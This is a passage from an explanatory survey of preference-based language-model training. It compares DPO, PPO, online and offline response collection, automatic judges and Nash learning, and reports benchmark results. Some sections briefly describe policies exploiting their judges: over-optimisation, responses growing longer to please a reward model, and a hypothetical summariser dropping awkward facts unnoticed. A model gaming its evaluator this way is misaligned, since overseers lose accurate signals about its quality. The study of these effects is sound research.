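To test the hypothesis, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three runs per setting. Both arms used DPO's loss and the same settings, so the choice of optimiser couldn't affect the result. One arm learned from the human comparisons. In the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. The second arm's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether the team used all the comparisons or only a fraction. A round of this training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human judgements.

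They then tried to rule out other causes:

- **More samples might make the search easier.** Nearly tripling the training data, by adding posts that only the reward model had labelled, barely changed the win rate.
- **Reward models might make better use of varied data.** The team replaced the human data with summaries from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o. The reward model still improved the DPO policy.
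- **DPO might be worse at staying near the reference policy.** Both arms used the same form of penalty, and the gap remained. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes in other experiments.

If the hypothesis is right, the gap should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the reward model brought a gain of about one point at most. In the second, the true reward was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, and the reward model brought no gain, since anyone who knew that summary well enough to judge could copy it.

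But the result of the two-word test has another possible explanation. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so the stored comparisons cover a larger share of what the policy might write, which should help DPO however complex the reward is. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

### How well a policy ranks answers

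A policy trained with DPO gives every answer an implicit reward, so it can also serve as a reward model, though it tends to be worse than a separate one. In the summarisation experiments, a separate reward model predicted held-out choices best, followed by the sum of the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model, and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many summaries.

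In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence on specific words. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens. If training raises the score of "The cup is full", a reward model is likely to also raise the score of "There is no room left in the mug", because the two sentences have similar representations. The implicit reward of the second sentence may stay the same or even fall, because that sentence uses different words.

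The team trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-generated comparisons, starting from six language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Separate reward models were usually more accurate on ordinary test answers and on paraphrased or translated ones. On maths and code, which were new to both, implicit rewards did about as well or better.

Razin and colleagues also challenge the idea that implicit rewards rank badly because a policy has to learn to write good answers. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, although the same policy never produced a correct route. They prove that, in general, a policy can rank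 answers accurately without being able to produce correct ones. For example, a policy ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one if it makes correct answers twice as likely as the reference does and incorrect ones slightly less likely. But if the reference finds a correct route once in a billion attempts, this policy still finds only two in a billion.

This conflicts with Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the lower ranking accuracy. It is weaker evidence against their claim about the final policy, since a model that recognises good answers but can't write them isn't much use. Reinforcement learning might not have helped here either, because it needs the model to produce an occasional correct answer to reward.

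### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The scaling-law study of direct methods found that over-optimisation occurs even without a reward model. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO is more vulnerable to it than PPO. They prove that the policies that minimise DPO's loss include every policy PPO can reach through a learned reward, plus others that PPO can't reach.

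Their example of such a solution, like the earlier one with answer C, gives about 90% of the probability to an answer that nobody compared. But it relies on the reference policy giving that answer a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. If the probability is merely tiny, a reward model that has never seen the answer could overrate it by enough to produce the same policy. The real difference between the two methods is which policies training tends to find. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces its penalty only at the optimum, not during training.

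In an experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that had not been compared with any other from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO's penalty on its own samples kept them rare. Xu and colleagues then studied the problem in SafeRLHF, a real dataset whose answers differ from those their Llama 2 model had learned to write. Models scored the results below, measuring helpfulness relative to an existing chatbot.

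| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on new answers, labelled by a reward model | 99.9% | −2.96 |
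| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Better-matched data made DPO much safer, and repeated rounds made it as safe as PPO. None of these changes matched PPO on both measures.

### PPO and DPO on benchmarks

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on dialogue and programming. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. The differences in programming were much larger. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the starting model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4% and repeated DPO 3.2%. Ordinary DPO solved none because it had begun to write meaningless code. The feedback for the programming tasks came from running the programs on test cases, so these results show a difference between the algorithms but not whether a learned reward model helps.

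PPO also needed careful tuning to succeed. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in another programming benchmark before PPO, but only 18.0% after a basic version of it. Rescaling the estimates of how much better each action was than expected brought this back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the current one raised it to 44.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing from PPO even with these changes.

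In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2, an openly available 13-billion-parameter model, on five datasets and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks. The average was 56.8 before preference training.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
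| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO led by an average of 0.7 points ($p < 0.05$). It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 12 points higher. PPO also scored higher with Llama 3 8B, 64.9 against 64.1, although a sentence in the paper states the reverse.

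The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When models were trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets, their average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Two versions of Chatbot Arena produced the lowest scores, mainly because they made the model less safe, but without them the range is still 56.2 to 61.0. The spread across a dozen datasets will naturally be wider than the gap between two algorithms, but PPO never gained more than 1.2 points over DPO on any dataset. Size doesn't explain the differences between datasets. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 comparisons, did as well as Anthropic's data, with about 159,000.

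Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion greatly improved selection among 16 stored answers, but after PPO the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of school-level maths. Unlike DPO, a reward model allows the policy to be trained on prompts nobody has labelled. Using the larger reward model and prompts similar to those in a maths test raised accuracy on that test from 46% to 62%.

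### What each comparison changes

Several of these experiments change more than the reward model, which makes their results harder to interpret.

| Comparison | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues; the ranking tests of Swamy and colleagues | How the program computes the reward | Accuracy in ranking answers |
| Shi and colleagues, with fewer comparisons | How the program computes the reward | Quality of the learned reward |
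| Swamy and colleagues, summaries | Reward model and source of responses | Quality of the policy |
| Ivison and colleagues; Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Reward model, source of responses and optimiser | Quality of the policy |
| Xu and colleagues, programming | Source of responses and optimiser | Quality of the policy |

The studies that isolate the learning approach mostly test rankings, and the ones that test policies also give the reward-based side fresh responses. One result from Swamy and colleagues comes close to separating the effect of the learning approach from that of fresh responses. When the stored summaries came from the starting model, they had that same model write new ones and the reward model label them. With responses from the same source in both arms, the reward-based arm did about as well as ordinary DPO. The reward model improved results once it labelled summaries from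 the DPO-trained policy instead. This suggests that a reward model is useful for labelling responses the original comparisons didn't cover, though measuring the contribution of fresh responses requires experiments that vary only the sampling.

### The case for direct training

Besides needing two fewer networks, DPO avoids the usually slow step of generating text during training. In the summarisation experiments, the reward-based arm had to write and score 25 summaries for every post. DPO also has fewer settings to get wrong, and PPO with small batches may make a model worse than it was before training. But DPO needs tuning too. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning it and got much higher scores than earlier studies had reported.

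For many teams, the remaining difference may not justify the cost. On UltraFeedback, DPO improved Tülu 2 by 4.2 points and PPO improved it by 5.4. A team that can't afford both PPO and better data would probably do well to choose the data. DPO is also safer if the only available reward model is poor. Shi and colleagues suggest that a poor reward model is why DPO beat PPO in some of their first experiments, where the reward model started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes through the data.

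## How often to collect new responses

A policy can learn from responses that another model wrote a year ago, from responses it has just written itself, or from anything in between. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much the age of the responses matters by keeping the loss fixed and changing only where the responses came from. They used IPO, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* had already shown can train on fresh responses without any change.

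### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues fitted a "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters to human comparisons, then used it to relabel every stored pair. In the offline arm, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on those pairs. In the online arm, they trained a "proxy" preference model of the same size on the same pairs, then used it to choose between two new responses that the policy generated for each prompt. If anything, the setup favoured the offline arm, because its labels came straight from the gold model and the team tried many more settings for it.

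The experiment covered four datasets: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A policy that has moved far from the starting model isn't directly comparable with one that has barely moved, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They used the gold model to measure each policy's win rate against a fixed, strong opponent.

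In both arms of the experiment, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence increased. At the same divergence, policies trained on fresh responses were generally better, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

### Testing five explanations

One possible explanation is that an online policy sees a much wider variety of responses over a whole run than a stored file contains. To test this, the team saved every pair that an online run produced, 32 at each of 4,000 steps, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. When the order was random, the policy did little better than one trained on the original file, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light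 shuffling did no harm. Having the right responses in the data therefore wasn't enough, because the policy had to train on them at about the time when it was likely to write them itself.

To test whether the stored responses were simply too poor, the team had a fully trained online policy write both responses in every pair and asked the gold model to label them. A policy trained on these pairs barely improved on the starting model and remained far worse than the policy that had written them. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from an online policy after 800 steps worked better. Pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000 didn't help in the same way, even though they also differed clearly in quality. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the starting model had been fine-tuned on responses from it. Stored data seems to work best when it resembles what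 the policy already writes.

The third test examined whether better ranking could explain the online arm's success, since the proxy preference model ranked responses more accurately than the policies' implicit rewards did. Policies trained on stored pairs ranked 60–70% of those pairs correctly. Policies trained on fresh responses ranked fewer than half correctly, yet they wrote better responses. Even among the offline policies, accuracy was only weakly related to win rate. An offline policy learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas an online policy's responses change as it learns from each batch. None of the policies could rank its own new responses significantly better than chance. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy writes, but a more accurate judge of new responses may still account for part of the online arm's advantage.

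Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the winning response. The gap between training on stored and fresh responses remained, except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, a policy trained on the shuffled online pairs did about as well as the online policy, so coverage does explain the gap here. The order of the data may matter mainly when training also lowers the probability of rejected responses.

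Increasing policy size to 3 billion or 11 billion parameters slowly narrowed the gap between training with and without fresh responses, but didn't close it. Policies trained on the shuffled pairs caught up faster on two of the three tasks tested, which suggests that coverage explains more of the gap as models grow. Either trend might not hold for models many times larger.

### Refreshing every few steps

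If light shuffling does no harm, the responses may not need to be completely fresh. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two copies of the model. The trainer updates one copy, and the generator writes responses with the other. Every $s$ steps, the generator copies the trainer's weights. At $s = 1$, every response comes from the current policy. At $s = 10$, responses come from a policy at most nine updates old. At $s = \infty$, the starting model writes all the responses before training begins.

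They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, with the DPO loss on two kinds of task. For maths problems, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. For requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, a reward model scored several responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. Every schedule used the same source of labels, so the labels did not put the stored responses at a disadvantage.

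The table also includes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The first two score columns give accuracy in maths, and the last two give results from open-ended tests judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
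|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, $s = \infty$ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | not tested | not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Collecting new responses periodically brings most of the gain from collecting them at every step. In maths, refreshing every 100 steps brought at least nine tenths of the improvement that fully fresh responses brought over stored ones. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 steps did the same. On Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 steps brought only about 40% of the improvement, but the figure was 97% when an older version of GPT-4 judged the same test, so the low figure may be due more to the judge than to the schedule. The small differences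 among the refreshed MATH500 runs mean little, since each score has a standard error of more than a point.

Such long intervals didn't work for the open-ended tasks. These tasks used only 1,000 prompts, which the trainer went through in about 32 steps, and training with $s = 100$ was too unstable to use. A designer therefore needs to test an interval again before using it on a different task.

A longer interval saves time because the generator can write all the responses for the next $s$ steps in parallel while the trainer is working, but the other difficulties of training on fresh responses remain. In maths, the policy's choice of next word became much less varied, and responses could collapse to a very short length if the reference policy stayed fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues could prevent that collapse by updating the reference policy along with the generator. This makes the effect of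 freshness harder to isolate, because updating the reference policy may itself improve the policy.

### Who judges the new responses

Each online run by Tang and colleagues produced 128,000 new pairs of responses. At one minute per pair, a person would need more than 2,100 hours to judge them all, and training would stop after every 32 pairs to wait for the judgments, so another program has to judge them instead.

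The usual choice is a reward or preference model fitted to stored comparisons. Tang and colleagues tested their proxy preference model on pairs from an online run, and it became less accurate as the run went on and the policy moved away from the stored data.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a general language model as the judge instead. At each step, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt. A larger language model, prompted with judging instructions, picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice with DPO or a similar loss. Language models can favour whichever response comes first, so the program presents each pair in both orders and averages the scores. The method doesn't require fitting a reward model, and the judge's training isn't limited to one dataset of old responses.

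The policy was a very small version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, and the judge was a large version. Human raters then compared responses from policies trained this way with those from policies trained on stored human comparisons. One of the losses, SLiC, widens the gap between two responses only until the gap is large enough.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
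|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Reddit summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Reddit summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The margins are large and come from human judges, but the online policies learned from a language model's labels and the offline policies from human labels, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from fresh responses. Guo and colleagues also had raters compare four summaries of each post side by side. Raters preferred the summary from online DPO 58% of the time and the ones from reinforcement learning with a reward model only 3% or 6%, depending on whether the labels came from AI or people. The reinforcement learning policies had also trained on fresh responses, so freshness alone doesn't explain online DPO's advantage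 over them.

When a language model is the judge, its instructions are easy to change. After the team told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the trained model's responses fell from an average of about 120 tokens to 40 and were still better than the starting model's. Making the same change with a reward model would require collecting new labels and fitting the model again.

A language model judge can give numerical scores as well as pairwise choices. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores agree with people more often than the choices do. The reverse tends to be true of human labellers. The method uses the scores to weight each fresh response in supervised fine-tuning, and it did better than online AI feedback with GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator.

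### When nobody reads the new responses

With both kinds of automatic judge, errors accumulate unnoticed. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and the policies' responses grew longer during training. The team corrected for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep. Training a policy only on the open-ended requests also reduced its accuracy on MATH500, a maths benchmark, from 47.4% to 35.0%. The reward model's scores did not reveal this drop, but the team could detect it because a program can check maths answers. Training on open-ended requests and maths together raised accuracy to 57.3%.

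Many qualities have no such check. If a summariser gradually leaves out more awkward facts and the judge doesn't penalise this, collecting more fresh responses will only reinforce the omissions. The endless rallies in Pong similarly went uncorrected once labelling had stopped. Repeated rounds of human comparisons, such as Anthropic's weekly ones, can catch these problems, though always after some delay.

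It is cheaper to have an expert review a small number of new responses and pass the criticism to the automatic judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to write plans for research experiments. Another copy of Haiku scores the plans using detailed written feedback from an expert. The expert in this test was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment can show how much a few good reviews help, but not whether human experts' reviews would work as well.

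### What stored responses have to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain mathematically why fresh responses can help even if all the human judgements are old. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the probability that a policy gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

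The stored responses come from the reference policy, so a large ratio means that a policy relies on something the data rarely contain. Global coverage requires the limit to hold for every possible policy. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. The shortfall from the best policy, after the penalty, is then at most of the order of

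$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

Reinforcement learning gets the smaller constant because it computes the KL penalty on new responses. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. No policy can then raise its average score by more than $2R$, so the best policy's penalty is at most $2R$ and its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$.

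DPO has no such limit. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the stored data contain only two responses, and DPO's implicit reward is too low by just 0.01 for both. Each response then gets $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of its correct probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to responses outside the data. Song and colleagues use a case like this to prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Complete failure requires a reference probability of exactly zero, as in Xu and colleagues' example, but probability can move to responses outside the data even without that condition.

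Local coverage can also be a demanding requirement. If the reference policy gives a response once in a million times, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 from it can give that response about 9.5% of the time, so the ratio of the two probabilities can still be about 95,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence doesn't keep this ratio small. The theory therefore explains why DPO is more vulnerable to poor coverage than reinforcement learning, but it gives little indication of how large the difference is in practice.

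It also suggests a fix, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to stored comparisons and a KL penalty to fresh responses. The policy has to write new responses, but nobody has to judge them, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities. The table shows results for summarising Reddit posts, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 comparing the summaries against human-written ones.

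| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Some of the benefit of fresh responses therefore doesn't require new labels. PPO still had a higher win rate in comparable published tests, so judging the new responses probably adds some benefit. On a general chat benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also scored higher with HyPO (30.7%) than with DPO (28.4%).

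This theory is consistent with the shuffling experiment. The shuffled file contained responses from many successive policies, but at any given step, the policy being trained would have written few of them. The loss could therefore hardly restrain the policy's current behavior.

### Choosing which responses to compare

When people or other judges can compare new responses in every round, the designer must also choose which ones to show them. A common principle is optimism, which means trying responses of uncertain quality because they may be good. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimism can fail when feedback comes only as comparisons.

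One example has three possible responses: A, with a reward of 1, and B and C, each with a reward of 0. The program measures its uncertainty relative to A. Its estimates of how much better B and C might be are uncertain, so its policy gives mostly B and C and asks for a comparison between the two. The answer provides no information about how either compares with A, so the program's estimates for both stay just as optimistic. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays much worse than the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $r_{\max}/\beta$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If that ratio is 10, this can last about 11,000 rounds.

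Comparing each new response with one from the reference policy avoids this trap but creates another. If the reference policy is poor, the new response nearly always wins, and the program can't tell a good response from a very good one. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, much as the robot algorithm with random reward weights did. The opponent improves as training goes on, so the comparisons stay informative. They prove that total regret over $T$ rounds then grows roughly as

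$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ for the small values of $\beta$ that developers use. The proof covers a problem with no prompts and a fixed list of possible responses, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length. A language model can write so many different responses that this bound has no practical value for it, though the advice about opponents may still be useful.

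### Making stored responses serve

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) claims that fresh responses aren't essential. It draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky choices, which holds that they give too much weight to unlikely extremes. On one version of the theory's standard curve, people treat a 1% chance of the best outcome as if it were almost 6%. The paper proposes that people perceive a language model's possible responses with the same distortion, and that training works best on responses that match this perception. Fresh samples match it more closely than stored responses do, but a program could get the same effect by selecting stored data or limiting how it uses them.

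The practical method makes two changes to an existing loss:

- Every $k$ steps, the program replaces the reference policy with the trained policy from one step earlier.
- Before computing the loss, it limits the ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference policy's for each token. In most experiments, it cut off ratios below 0.22 or above 4.48.

The team tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from responses individually marked as good or bad. Other models had written the stored responses, and one reward model labelled both the stored and fresh data. Training on fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as ordinary training on stored ones. With the two changes, training on stored responses did about as well as training on fresh ones, and for GRPO it was more than six times faster.

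In maths, they tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, refreshing its responses every 64 steps instead of every step. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, but the modified version matched fully fresh training, with both solving 59.3% of the test problems. This result agrees well with the DPO results at $s = 100$, but it isn't evidence for using a permanently fixed file of responses, since the policy still wrote new ones at intervals.

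When the team trained on the quarter of the stored responses to which the reference policy assigned the lowest probability, results were clearly worse than with the rest. In that quarter, the typical probability of a token was between about 36% and 70%. Tang and colleagues similarly found that stored responses help most if the starting model might have written them.

The evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence for its psychological explanation. Liu and colleagues took the shape of the distortion from experiments with monetary gambles and didn't measure how people perceive a language model's responses. Automatic judges supplied all the feedback and evaluations, and whether a maths answer is correct doesn't depend on perception. When the researchers removed one change at a time, updating the reference policy accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, results were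 as poor as with ordinary offline training. A simpler explanation is that a fixed reference policy holds training back, and limiting each token's ratio keeps training under control once the reference is updated. In that case, some of the advantage that earlier experiments attributed to fresh responses may have come from updating the reference policy.

Updating the reference at every step made the reward collapse on maths tasks, while any interval from 12 to 24 steps worked. Liu and colleagues describe the match with online training as a pattern they observed and don't claim that it will hold for every dataset.

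### Schedules in training practice

The same training run can be called offline or online if an old reward model judges new responses. Li and Yan describe most implementations of RLHF as offline because developers collect the preference data once. Lanchantin and colleagues report that most openly available implementations of GRPO are fully online because the current policy writes new responses at every step.

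Developers later got better results from DPO by repeating it with new responses from the updated model, rather than using only stored comparisons. In training for reasoning, it has become standard to generate new responses and check them automatically. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO at large scale to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025, on problems with checkable answers, and also trained the model on open-ended tasks.

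Training that is meant to use only fresh responses often uses slightly stale ones in practice. Developers who use PPO commonly make several updates before copying the new weights to the generator, and Liu and colleagues note that large systems tolerate some lag between the generator and the policy being trained. This lag is more useful when a model works as an agent and a single attempt at a task takes a long time. For such tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues suggest refreshing the generator intermittently, so that the trainer can keep updating the policy while slow attempts are still running.

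## Learning which option wins instead of a score

The remaining approach is to learn a preference model, which predicts winners without giving scores. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) used such a model to choose an agent's actions. They saw a ranking of actions as a compromise between learning an exact value for every action and learning only the best one. An agent doesn't need exact values to act well, but if it learns only the best action, it has no guide to which alternatives are worth exploring.

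### A classifier for every pair of actions

The method needs a simulator and a fixed list of actions. It works as follows:

1. The program samples a set of states.
2. In each state, it tries every action several times. Each trial, called a rollout, begins with that action and then follows the current policy.
3. The program compares the rollouts for each pair of actions. If one action does significantly better, it records a preference for that action in that state.
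4. A separate classifier for each pair of actions learns to predict the winner from the state.
5. The new policy counts the classifiers' predictions as votes and takes the action with the most. The program then repeats the rollouts with this policy.

Training one classifier for each pair of actions takes 136 classifiers when there are 17 actions. Their votes can be weighted, so that a classifier that gives one action an 80% chance of winning adds 0.8 to that action's total and 0.2 to the other's. Rollouts make action preferences easier to judge because, as Wirth and colleagues point out, the expert can look at what happens under the current policy and doesn't have to imagine the best policy.

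In the first case study, the agent had to balance a pendulum on a cart or drive a car out of a valley, choosing from 3 to 17 actions, each a different level of force. The simulator's numerical reward determined the preferences. An older method learned only from states where one action was significantly better than all the others. With nine actions, it could use 27% of the sampled states for the pendulum and 15% for the car, while the pairwise method could use 78% and 54%. As the number of actions grew, the older method succeeded less often, but the pairwise method's success rate hardly changed.

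The second case study used the simulated cancer treatment that Busa-Fekete and colleagues later used. A rule compared the treatments, and when it couldn't rank two of them, the program recorded no preference. The learned policy had a lower death rate than random doses or any of the four constant doses. But the rule made 60 comparisons per state, and the program needs new comparisons whenever the policy changes, so a person doing this instead of the rule would need a lot of time.

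### Preferences that no score can reproduce

Because a language model has far too many possible responses to train a classifier for each pair, a single network reads the prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Its predictions don't have to agree with any set of scores. Suppose people prefer response A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No scores can match this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

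If people compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores A at 0.42, C at 0 and B at −0.42.

| Pair | Actual preference | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit ranks A first because A beats B by a large margin, even though C beats A. It predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. Weighted voting would also choose A, with 1.3 votes against 1.0 for C and 0.7 for B, so learning pairwise predictions doesn't help much if the next step turns them back into a total for each option.

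The scores also depend on which responses people compare. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent exactly. In the example, if 90% of the responses are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, C gets the highest score. If 90% are C, B gets the highest score, and if 90% are B, A gets it. Refitting the reward model to each new policy's responses could therefore move the policy from A to C to B and back to A. A perfect preference model would predict 90%, 60% and 60% in every case, although a real one needs enough examples of each pair.

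### A policy that no rival beats

Without scores to maximise, the policy needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. It defines a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to maximize the probability that people prefer that policy's responses. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because the game treats both players alike, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

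In the example, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

| Rival always gives | Equilibrium policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% + 2/3 × 60% = 50% |
| B | 1/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 50% + 2/3 × 40% = 50% |
| C | 1/6 × 40% + 1/6 × 60% + 2/3 × 50% = 50% |

A rival policy that mixes the three responses also wins 50% of the time. But a policy that always gives A, the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score, loses to C 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives C most often because only C beats A, which would otherwise win heavily against B. If one response beat all the others, the equilibrium policy would always give it.

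Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty for both players and prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium in small steps:

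$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

The opponent $\tilde\pi_t$ is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, and $\eta$ is the step size. If both policies give A, B and C equally often, the average win rates are 60%, 40% and 50%. With $\eta = 1$, one step raises A's share from 33% to 37% and lowers B's to 30%. As A becomes more common, C wins more often and its share begins to grow.

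A policy that plays only against itself can keep circling the equilibrium in this way. Blending in the reference policy damps the circling, and the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ steps, where $\tau$ is the penalty weight. This bound applies to a short list of responses with known win rates, and it is loose. At $\tau = 0.008$, the value used in the experiments below, the bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 steps.

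For a language model, the program draws one response from the policy and one from an approximation of the blend. It then does an ordinary reinforcement learning update, where the reward is the preference model's prediction minus both one half and the penalty.

### Results on Reddit summaries

Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. The preference model agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on about 76%. The researchers then trained policies against different opponents, and PaLM 2 judged the results. Where the opponent is a blend, the percentage is the reference policy's weight in it.

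| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend, 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend, 25% | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Blend, 37.5% | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Blend, 50% | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Blend, 62.5% | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Blend, 75% | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Starting model only | 94.3% | 14.8% |

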